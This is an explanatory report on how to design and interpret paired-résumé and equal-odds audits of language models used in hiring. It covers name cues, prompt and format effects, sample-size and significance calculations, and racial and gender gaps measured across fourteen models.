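# Auditing language models for hiring bias: what equal treatment and equal odds of success can and cannot establish

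## What a hiring-bias audit compares

A hiring-bias audit tests whether a system for screening job applications treats people differently by race, gender or other group membership. Here the system is a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can read a job advertisement and a résumé and reply in words or numbers. Employers use these models near the start of hiring. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports that such tools extract skills and employment histories from applications, match them to the job and assess applicants against qualifications that a recruiter has approved. The output may be a yes or no, a score, a checklist of qualifications or a ranking of several applicants. A recruiter may still make the final decision, but the model's output affects which applications the recruiter reads carefully.

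Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a simple screener of this kind using the files of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For each applicant, they gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They asked it for a written summary and ratings from 1 to 5, including an overall recommendation from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". The language model needed only instructions, without examples of past hiring decisions, whereas older screening software learned from applicants whom people had already rated.

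That ease of use is one reason people outside the AI companies want to test the results. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many small companies and government agencies screen with general-purpose models without customizing them, though there is no reliable count because of business secrecy. They add that it is unclear whether the AI companies offer any guarantee of validity that others could verify. A model's internal workings are largely opaque, so inspecting them helps little, but anyone with access to the model can change its inputs and record its outputs.

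Applicants are badly placed to audit hiring tools themselves. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools of some kind, not only language models, in hiring. It says one possible reason for the small number of lawsuits is that applicants don't know about the software. Workday, the software company being sued, denies the claims and says it tests its products rigorously. New York City has required independent bias audits of such tools since July 2023.

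### Two designs

A counterfactual audit changes only the group an applicant appears to belong to and records whether the decision changes. The usual form is the paired-résumé audit, or correspondence audit, which uses two résumés that are identical except for a signal of the applicant's group, most often the name.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen models. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they wrote applicant profiles that listed schooling, past employers, age and gender. They made two versions of each profile, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The model saw one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. If the white-named version gets a yes and the Black-named version a no, the name is the only thing in the application that can explain the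 difference.

Economists developed this design to study human employers. Survey data could not settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see details about applicants that researchers don't, and those details might explain any difference in outcome. Some researchers had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but the actors were never identical and knew the study's purpose. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan instead sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned distinctively white names to half the résumés and distinctively African-American names to the other half. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones. This gap of 3.20 percentage points was about as large as the effect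 of eight extra years of work experience.

The résumés sent to any one employer differed from each other, because identical ones would have looked odd. Names were assigned to résumés at random, so across thousands of résumés, white and Black names appeared on applications of the same average quality. An auditor of language models can skip this step and submit the identical résumé twice, because the model retains nothing from one separate query to the next.

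Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the experiment on a far larger scale, with 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days. The raw gap is 2.0 points (2.1 if calculated from the rounded rates). A regression that adjusts for the other details of the applications puts it at 2.1 points, or about 9% of the Black contact rate. Gao and colleagues misreport the gap as 1.6 points and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in their panel, exceeded the human employers with a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names. Compared with the original figure, the model's gap was roughly the same as the employers'.

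Kline and colleagues also showed that an average can hide large differences between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women fared almost the same overall, but some companies favoured men and others women.

Neither experiment could observe how anyone performed in the job, because the applicants did not exist. An equal-odds audit simulates those outcomes. Its designer invents a hiring task and gives every group the same probability of success, without telling the model. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts its task from a psychology experiment on people. The model acts as a consultant who fills vacancies in a fictional city for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each of 40 rounds has one vacancy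 and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picks an applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded.

Every hire succeeds with probability 0.9, regardless of group or job. Any way of choosing therefore yields 36 successes on average, and the model has no difference between the groups to discover. The leading models that Wu and colleagues tested still steered different groups into different classes of job, more sharply than human players did.

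### Three meanings of "bias"

Both designs claim to measure bias, but they do not compare the same things. A little notation helps to keep them apart.

- G is the applicant's group, here a or b.
- X is the résumé, meaning everything in the application except the cue to group.
- D is the decision: 1 if the model advances the applicant, 0 if not. D(x, a) is the decision on résumé x with a cue to group a.
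- Y is later success: 1 if the applicant would succeed in the job if hired, 0 if not.

The base rate of a group is the share of its applicants who would succeed if hired, or P(Y = 1 | G = g). The ground truth is how applicants would perform if hired, as opposed to how the model rates them. Employers normally learn this only for the people they hire.

In one sense, a model is biased if its decision changes when only the group cue changes: D(x, a) ≠ D(x, b) for some résumé x. A paired-résumé audit measures this kind of bias. The auditor doesn't need to know Y or who actually applies for the job.

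People also call a model biased when it advances one group more often than another. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the model advances, and the gap is the difference between two such rates, P(D = 1 | G = a) − P(D = 1 | G = b). Anyone who has the decisions and each applicant's group can compute the gap, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only a top rating of 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants; when they also counted a 4, white applicants passed more often. The estimates were imprecise, and even exact ones would not have shown whether the model favoured a group or that group's applicants were better qualified. To separate these explanations, they ran a counterfactual audit, using eight versions of every application that differed in the race and gender they signalled. The models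 of the time rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white applicants.

The remaining sense of bias concerns accuracy. Let q(x, g) be the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant from group g with résumé x would succeed. The model is biased in this sense if q(x, g) differs from P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g), the share of such applicants who would actually succeed, which an auditor can seldom observe.

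Castleman and colleagues constructed pairs of résumés in which one has all the relevant qualifications of the other and some more, so the right choice is known in advance. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the stronger résumé in 96% of such pairs. This construction establishes which applicant looks better on paper, and they caution that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring. In an equal-odds audit, the designer chooses the true probability of success and so knows it exactly. An estimate that puts Tufas above Wekis is therefore wrong, but uneven hiring does not by itself prove that the model's estimates are uneven.

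### One applicant pool, three models

These meanings differ even in a small example. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that the only relevant item on a résumé is a certificate. In both groups, 80% of the people with the certificate would succeed in the job, as would 30% of those without it. Sixty of the A applicants and 40 of the B applicants hold the certificate. The base rate of success is therefore 60% for A (48 people with the certificate and 12 without) and 50% for B (32 with and 18 without).

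Three models screen this pool. The *certificate rule* estimates an 80% chance for anyone with the certificate and 30% for anyone without it, regardless of group, and advances everyone at 50% or above. The *equal-share rule* makes the same estimates but advances 50 people from each group, taking certified applicants first and choosing at random between applicants with the same estimate when it can't advance them all. The *one-score rule* gives every applicant a 55% chance, the pool's average, and so advances them all.

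| | Does the decision change with the group cue? | Selection rates, A and B | Do the estimates match the ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate rule | No | 60% and 40% | Yes |
| Equal-share rule | Yes | 50% and 50% | Yes |
| One-score rule | No | 100% and 100% | No |

Each model passes two of the tests and fails the other. The certificate rule would pass any paired-résumé audit, because changing the name doesn't change the certificate, but it produces a 20-point gap. Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about a screener that deletes names and pronouns before rating applicants. A name-swapping audit would correctly find that the name has no effect, but group differences could still enter through the rest of the application.

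The equal-share rule closes the gap by treating identical résumés differently. It advances ten B applicants without the certificate and no A applicants without it, so changing the group on one of those ten résumés from B to A would lose the applicant the interview. The employer also gets fewer people who would succeed, 75 of the 100 advanced, compared with 80 under the certificate rule. The one-score rule appears faultless on the first two counts because it does no screening at all. Its estimate is 25 points too low for people with the certificate and 25 points too high for people without it. Averaged over each group, the estimate is five points too low for A and five points too high for B.

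The ongoing Workday case shows the same ambiguity. According to Claims Journal, the company says its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and not at protected traits. A seller of the certificate rule could truthfully say the same. In one of the claims that the judge allowed to go forward, the plaintiffs allege that the software can weed people out based on indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. An audit that changes only names cannot test that allegation, because both versions of the résumé have the same gaps.

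In the invented pool, the certificate predicts success equally well for both groups, so a model can make accurate estimates without using group membership. Suppose instead that 85% of certified A applicants would succeed but only 75% of certified B applicants would, and that the employer wants people with at least an 80% chance of success. Given identical résumés with the certificate, a model with accurate estimates for each group will advance the A applicant and reject the B applicant. This is statistical discrimination, the use of group membership as evidence about an individual's performance, and a paired-résumé audit will record it as bias. A model that ignores group will estimate 81% for everyone with the certificate and pass the audit, but its estimate will be four points too low for A and six points too high for B. In that pool, no model that acts on its own estimates can both pass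 the paired audit and be accurate for each group.

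## How to build a paired-résumé audit

A paired-résumé audit needs a set of résumés, a cue to the applicant's group, a job posting, a prompt and an answer format. Each choice can change the result, and a careless one can produce a gap that has nothing to do with race or gender.

### Real or synthetic résumés

Real applications are the best guide to how a model treats real applicants, but they are hard to obtain and slow to clean. Gaebler and colleagues got theirs through a public records request. They redacted addresses, emails, phone numbers and other people's names by hand. Then they removed anything that could contradict the new identity they planned to give each applicant: the name, the college, titles such as "Mr.", third-person pronouns, and any mention of a husband or wife, being a parent, ethnic background or appearance. They also removed the locations of jobs held during college,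 because those could reveal where the applicant had studied.

Traces of the original person remain after redaction. An applicant may have worked in a job that mostly women do, or speak a dialect associated with one ethnic group. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report in *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* that a statistical model could guess race and gender about as well from the redacted files as from the originals. Both résumés in a pair contain the same traces, so the traces can't create a false gap. But they can weaken the cue when they suggest one group and the name suggests another.

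Synthetic résumés don't need redacting and can cover far more occupations. For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 13 language models write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations, telling them to leave out names and gender cues. But similar instructions produce similar CVs. Rozado concedes that the candidates were more alike than those in an ordinary applicant pool, though perhaps no more alike than those on a final shortlist. He also concedes that real men and women may describe the same work in subtly different ways.

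A model may also favour text in its own style. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using a model from one family to write the résumés and a model from another to score them. Rozado tested the same models that had written the CVs, but every CV appeared once under a man's name and once under a woman's, so a preference for certain CVs helped men and women equally.

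### Choosing the cue

An explicit label, such as "Race: Black", leaves no doubt about the group, but it also looks like a test. *What's in a Name?* (2024) notes that GPT-4 and other popular models of the time often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race or gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, add that developers train models to respond carefully to such attributes, so a label may draw a more guarded answer than an indirect cue. They tried both labels and names in an audit of pain treatment, and neither produced a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But they also cite Tonneau and colleagues' study of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues to the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and the choice of cue could change the direction of the bias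 as well as its size.

A women's college or a historically Black college can signal a group too. But a college is also a qualification, and a model could prefer one to another for its reputation. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by randomly giving each version of a résumé one of three Texas universities with similar rankings and large, diverse student bodies.

Most auditors signal race and gender through names, which real résumés already contain. To find strong signals, Gaebler and colleagues trained a model to predict race and gender from 100,000 names in North Carolina's voter file. They kept the 20 pairs of first and last names most predictive of each of eight groups (four races by two genders). Using real pairs avoids rare combinations, such as a first name from one Asian ethnicity with a surname from another.

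Using many names per group matters because any single name has its own associations. An auditor who uses only "Greg" for white men can't tell a reaction to the name from a reaction to the group. Using 20 names per group lets the auditor estimate how much individual names affect the results. Gaebler and colleagues found that individual names had little effect, and adjusting for them barely changed the group differences.

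The auditor should also check that the model can detect the cue. Gaebler and colleagues showed the altered applications to each model again and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Most failures came from weaker models that refused or replied with nonsense. Without such a check, a gap of zero could mean that the model missed the cue. Even a model that can identify the group when asked may not detect it while rating a teacher.

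### What a name swap manipulates

Names signal more than race and gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, warns that the strength of the racial signal varies from name to name and overlaps with social class. Its own names for Hispanic applicants failed to isolate race. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest age, and a name may suggest that someone's family immigrated recently. If a model rates Lakisha below Emily, it may be reacting to any of these signals.

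Adding more names doesn't solve this problem if they all share the same association. Twenty Black names that all suggest a poor family will give a stable estimate of the combined effect of racial and class associations. An auditor can try to match names on the class and period they suggest, or include white names with working-class associations for comparison. Either way, the audit measures the effect of the cue, D(x, a) − D(x, b) in the notation above. Whether that is also an effect of race is disputed.

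The usual legal question is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race but otherwise the same. Phenomenal World (2019) traces this wording to a court decision that the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes in support of a causal theory of discrimination. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the whole model is wrong because social practices and meanings make up a racial category, so an experimenter can't change race while leaving them alone. To call an act discriminatory is also to say that it is wrong in a particular way. According to Kohler-Hausmann, that judgement requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of fair treatment given what it is, and a difference between two outcomes can't supply either.

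Many researchers reply that they study the perception of race, not race itself. An employer can see a name and form a belief about the applicant, whatever race ultimately is. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) dismisses this as a convenient assumption that makes race fit the causal model. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) try to show what goes wrong with it by imagining an experiment in a society that believes in witches. People see a woman mutter and wave a stick, and in one version she has a pointed hat and warts. Her movements are identical in both versions, but the hat changes what the rest of the scene means, so people who see it perceive a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself.

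The same could happen with a résumé. A year without work may look like travel under one name and like trouble under another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which Black names triggered beliefs about income and criminal records, and ask whether such beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black. If they are, a researcher who picks names to cancel them out is removing part of the effect under study. Doing so anyway, in order to compare people who deserve equal treatment, is a moral choice that the researcher should defend as one.

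Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends résumé experiments by arguing that they only have to change a signal of race, not anyone's race. The result bears on racial discrimination only if employers treat the name as a reliable sign of race and the names don't differ in what else they reveal. Weinberger accepts that whether a name meets these conditions depends partly on social facts and moral judgements, and thinks that someone who believes race is socially constructed can still learn something from swapping names.

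Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, questions an assumption that both camps share, namely that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Let y(z, v) be the decision on a file that signals race z (1 for Black, 0 for white) and has other traits v. An effect of race is then any contrast of the form

y(1, v) − y(0, v′).

A name swap keeps the applicant's other traits the same (v = v′). An audit could instead draw v from traits typical of Black applicants and v′ from traits typical of white applicants, so that neighbourhood, for example, changes along with race. Both contrasts are well defined, and the same randomized experiment can estimate either, but they can give different results. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters and found no preference for Hispanic candidates when all else was equal, but a clear preference when the candidates' other traits varied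 with ethnicity.

I think the paired audit survives this objection, but it should be described more narrowly. If a model rejects Lakisha and advances Emily on the same résumé, then an applicant named Lakisha has lost an interview because of her name, whichever account of race is right. The objection does show that the audit covers only part of what people mean by racial discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college, which kept the comparison clean, but their audit can't show whether a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges. An auditor could let colleges and neighbourhoods vary, as Leavitt suggests, but would then have to say which of those differences an employer may act on, a moral question that Kohler-Hausmann says no one can avoid.

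### The job posting and the prompt

Gaebler and colleagues' prompt asked for the hiring recommendation last, after the written summary and ratings for professionalism, experience and fit. To see whether the wording mattered, they had GPT-4 translate the prompt into a foreign language and back, four times, which changed words such as "teacher" to "educator". They also separately tried removing the written summary, removing the interview, and telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. In one variant they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

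In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran these variants only on GPT-3.5, a model with roughly average gaps. Women and minority applicants received higher ratings in every variant, including the one with the anti-discrimination instruction. Across the eleven models in the final audit, the rating gaps led to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, which were largest when only top-rated applicants passed. The researchers suspect that post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant, overcorrected for bias, but they didn't test this.

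Results that hold when the prompt is reworded may still change in actual use, and a prompt that omits company details an employer would include may hide a gap. The safest choice is to use the employer's own prompt and job posting. If the auditor doesn't have these, testing several postings and prompt wordings at least shows how much the result depends on them.

Auditors must also decide what to do with answers they can't use. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, gave no usable rating in 25.7% of cases, and that rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants than for white ones, so dropping those answers could distort the comparison. The more advanced models almost always gave usable ratings.

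### A score, a choice or a ranking

A yes-or-no question resembles the decision to offer an interview, but a slight preference will change the answer only for applicants near the borderline. Scores can show smaller differences. Asking the model to choose between two applicants, or to rank several, resembles making a shortlist and forces the model to separate people it might otherwise rate the same.

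Rozado gave each of 22 models a job description and two different CVs from the right occupation, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked it to pick the better candidate. The test was then repeated with the names swapped. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. Per 100 CV pairs, the number in which the woman won both rounds was about 14 higher than the number in which the man won both. All 22 models chose women more often than men, and so did the pooled results for each of the 70 occupations, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference was stronger in occupations where more women work.

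When Rozado asked the models to score the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, the gap almost disappeared. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, and no single model's gap was statistically significant after correction. A tiny difference in scores can become a visible difference in choices when a model has to pick between two nearly equal candidates, because even a slight preference can break the tie. An employer would therefore see little of this bias when using scores to reject the weakest half of applicants, but more when asking a model to choose between finalists.

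The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. Models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for that position. Swapping the names kept this preference from skewing the gender comparison, because each gender came first equally often. If Rozado had always listed the man first, the preference could have looked like a bias towards men.

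Small labelling details also affected the models' choices. The models chose "Candidate A" over "Candidate B" 52.3% of the time when those labels replaced names. Stating each candidate's gender on a separate line raised the women's share of choices to 58.9%. The models chose candidates with pronouns after their names over candidates without them 53.0% of the time, and the pronouns helped both men and women. Pronouns evidently influence a model through more than the gender they indicate, so they should appear on both versions of a résumé or on neither.

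In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question can reverse a bias. Martin Lukk's benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting data. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Depending on the request, the model rated an application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

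They found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points above white applicants, about half the gap Lukk found. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2. In the hiring rankings, a larger follow-up sample ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places. For lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

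Young and Matthews cite Vohra and Ravikiran's audit as evidence that the choice between rating and ranking applicants had effects rivalling those of demographics, but the audit found no effect from that choice. Roy and colleagues describe the audit more accurately when they refer to ties and the order of applicants. Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. However, the uncertainty range for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the audit doesn't prove that order matters more.

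In an audit that ranks otherwise identical résumés, a tie doesn't show that a model is ignoring race on purpose. When four applications differed only in the race that the name suggested, the models declared a tie every time. They also did so when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie may just be the sensible answer to four nearly identical applications.

To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of four quality levels and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level and in each place on the list. No single prompt looked like an audit. When asked in an open question what a request had been for, the models described 89% of the identical sets as bias tests but only 2% of the mixed ones. Multiple-choice questions were useless for this purpose, because the models picked "a test of fairness" for 74% of sets that contained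 no contrast between groups.

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because they thought forcing a model to rank identical applications would only reveal a preference for certain positions in the list. Rozado forced a choice between CVs that were similar but not identical, and found a preference for women as well as for the CV listed first. The two audits also used different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. An auditor with enough time should test applications both one at a time and in the format the employer uses, and show every set in more than one order.

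### Randomness and the number of pairs

A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each word. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely word, which removes most but not all of the variation. Vohra and Ravikiran used 0, and Gaebler and colleagues kept each model's default. Rozado drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each CV pair and used it for both rounds. The employer's setting, if known, is the one to test. A low temperature makes comparisons less noisy, but it can hide a shift in the odds of a yes that is too small to change the most likely answer.

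Reasoning modes deserve the same attention. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off wherever they could. When they turned it on for two models, Black applicants' rating advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, a result they regard as exploratory.

Before comparing groups, an auditor should send some prompts twice without changing anything. Young and Matthews cite a study of clinical decisions in which six models contradicted themselves in 2.5% to 23.7% of such repeats. If swapping a name changes 8% of a model's decisions, and repeating the prompt also changes 8%, the rate of change alone is not evidence of bias. The changes could still be evidence if they tend to favor one group.

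This noise also determines how many pairs the audit needs. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions of a résumé, and δ the smallest gap worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / δ)².

In trial runs by Gaebler and colleagues, ratings of the same applicant varied by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale. If that is the standard deviation of one rating, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and detecting a gap of 0.1 points takes about 390 pairs. Their study used 801 applicants with eight versions each, or 6,408 applications per model. Yes-or-no audits can need many more pairs. Suppose 5% of pairs are discordant, meaning the model advances one version and rejects the other. Detecting a gap of one percentage point then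 takes about 3,900 pairs.

The formula assumes that each pair comes from a different résumé. Vohra and Ravikiran had 480 applications for single ratings in each field, but made them from 12 profiles and 40 names. That is enough to measure the effect of a name on those 12 profiles, but it is weaker evidence about résumés in general, and using more names would not strengthen it.

Giving every résumé every name, or at least the same number of names from each group, keeps differences between résumés from looking like bias. In a side test of different wordings, Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. It appeared because their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

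They also planted artificial biases in their triage rankings to test whether the method would find them. The method estimated a planted bias of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted biases of 0.10 or less, the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Any auditor can run this test with little effort to get a rough idea of the smallest bias the audit could have caught.

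### A toolkit for applicant tracking systems

Companies retrain their screening systems often, and building a new audit by hand each time is expensive. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, built a toolkit that automates audits of applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and rank applications. A language model first writes résumés without personal details, including some that deliberately don't fit the job. The model then rewrites each résumé to add a cue about the applicant's gender, age, place of residence, language or disability, with instructions not to change the qualifications. The system being tested ranks all the résumés, and the toolkit computes nine measures and labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

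Including unsuitable applicants is a good idea, though most audits don't do it. A system that rated everyone from a certain group too highly would look harmless in an audit with only strong résumés, because strong applicants would still do well. Adding weak résumés would reveal the problem, because weak applicants from that group would make the shortlist.

The toolkit's check for whether rewriting changed an applicant's qualifications needs repair before anyone relies on it. It compares the ranking system's scores before and after the rewrite, but those scores are what the audit is testing. A lower score could mean that the system penalizes disability or that the rewrite weakened the applicant's qualifications. A better check would remove the disability cue from the rewritten résumé and have people, or an unrelated model, compare the rest with the original.

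The rankings also can't detect a penalty applied equally to a whole group, because the toolkit ranks the altered résumés only against others with the same alteration. If a system took 0.2 points off the score of every older woman, their order would stay the same, and so would the eight measures that depend on rank. Only the average change in score would reveal the penalty. Placing one altered résumé at a time among unaltered competitors would fix this, and it is closer to what happens to a real applicant.

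In their worked example, Yashwant and colleagues ranked 100 applicants for each of five jobs, using a model that measures the similarity of texts. Of 90 results, 86 passed, four called for investigation and none failed. One of the four concerned the neutral résumés, so it can't be a sign of bias. Another concerned the version that suggested an older woman with a disability, which shifted applicants by 5.3 places on average. The design can't show which of those three traits was responsible, because each of the nine versions in the example changes at least two traits, although the method is supposed to add one at a time. The example also lacks a second neutral rewriting, which would have shown how far applicants move when only the phrasing changes.

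## How to calculate the gap, and what a zero gap leaves open

### One result worked by hand

When a model answers yes or no to both versions of a résumé, the pair can come out in four ways. The model can advance both versions, reject both, advance only the white-named one or advance only the Black-named one. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with these results:

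| | Black-named version: yes | Black-named version: no |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version: yes | about 21,200 | 953 |
| White-named version: no | 443 | about 1,500 |

The counts of 953 and 443 are exact. The other two are estimates based on the model's overall yes rate, which is rounded to 91%.

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named version does, and n the number of all pairs. The selection rate for white names is (both + b)/n, and for Black names it is (both + c)/n, where "both" is the number of pairs with two yeses. Subtracting one from the other gives

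gap = (b − c)/n = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

Pairs with two yeses raise both rates equally, and pairs with two noes raise neither. Only pairs with one yes and one no (discordant pairs) can create a gap, and here there are 1,396 of them, 5.8% of the total.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the uneven split among those discordant pairs. If names gave neither group an advantage, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, about 698 should favour white names, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual number is 255 higher, more than 13 standard deviations. The usual formula is

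χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

The 1 is a small correction for applying a smooth curve to whole-number counts. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value above 10.83 is significant at the 0.1% level.

A small gap can produce a large χ². If the same 1,396 discordant pairs had occurred among 240,240 pairs instead of 24,024, χ² would still be 186, but the gap would be only 0.21 points. The auditor should report the gap with a margin of error. Its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n, or 0.16 points here, which gives a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.4 points. An auditor who treated the two groups as separate samples would get a standard error of 0.26 points and would need nearly three times as many résumés for the same precision.

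### Shared postings and repeated tests

These formulas assume that each pair is a separate piece of evidence. Gao and colleagues used each of 6,006 job postings for four pairs. If a posting makes the model unusually sensitive to names, perhaps because the applicants are a borderline fit, all four pairs may lean the same way. In the extreme case where the four always agreed, the audit would contain only 6,006 independent results, and the true standard error would be twice as large as the formula suggests. More generally, the variance grows by a factor of

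1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pairs per posting and ρ is the correlation between their results. With four pairs and a correlation of 0.1, the interval becomes 14% wider.

Gao and colleagues corrected for this clustering with a cluster bootstrap, in which a program draws 6,006 postings at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all four pairs from each and recalculates the gap. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. They also tried a second correction, averaging the four differences within each posting and treating that average as a single observation. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the bootstrap interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as the simple formula gives. Clustering made little difference in this audit, but an auditor can't know in advance whether it will.

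Names also repeat across pairs, and neither correction accounts for this. If a model is biased against a particular name, that bias affects every pair where the name appears. The intervals therefore apply to the names on Gao and colleagues' lists and may be too narrow for Black and white names in general.

Testing many models also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests fourteen unbiased models at the 5% level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, which matters here because every model was tested on the same profiles.

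### The results for fourteen models

In this table, a positive gap favours white names and a negative one favours Black names. The last column shows whether the gap remains significant after the Bonferroni correction.

| Model | Year | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Discordant pairs | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 5.8% | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | 9.5% | No |
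| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 3.8% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | 3.7% | No |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 8.1% | No |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 11.7% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 9.2% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 4.1% | Yes |
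| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 6.9% | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 5.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 7.4% | No |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 2.3% | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% | Yes |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early; the table gives the right year.

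GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured white names. Seven later models favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the gaps for Gemini and Grok are not significant after the correction. The other four show no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from before 2024. The audit is therefore good evidence that the later models don't share GPT-3.5-turbo's preference, but weak evidence about 2023 models in general. We can't tell from the size of the gap why the direction changed.

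The gender results look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve other models with gender results favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), although Gemma's gap isn't significant after correction. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap.

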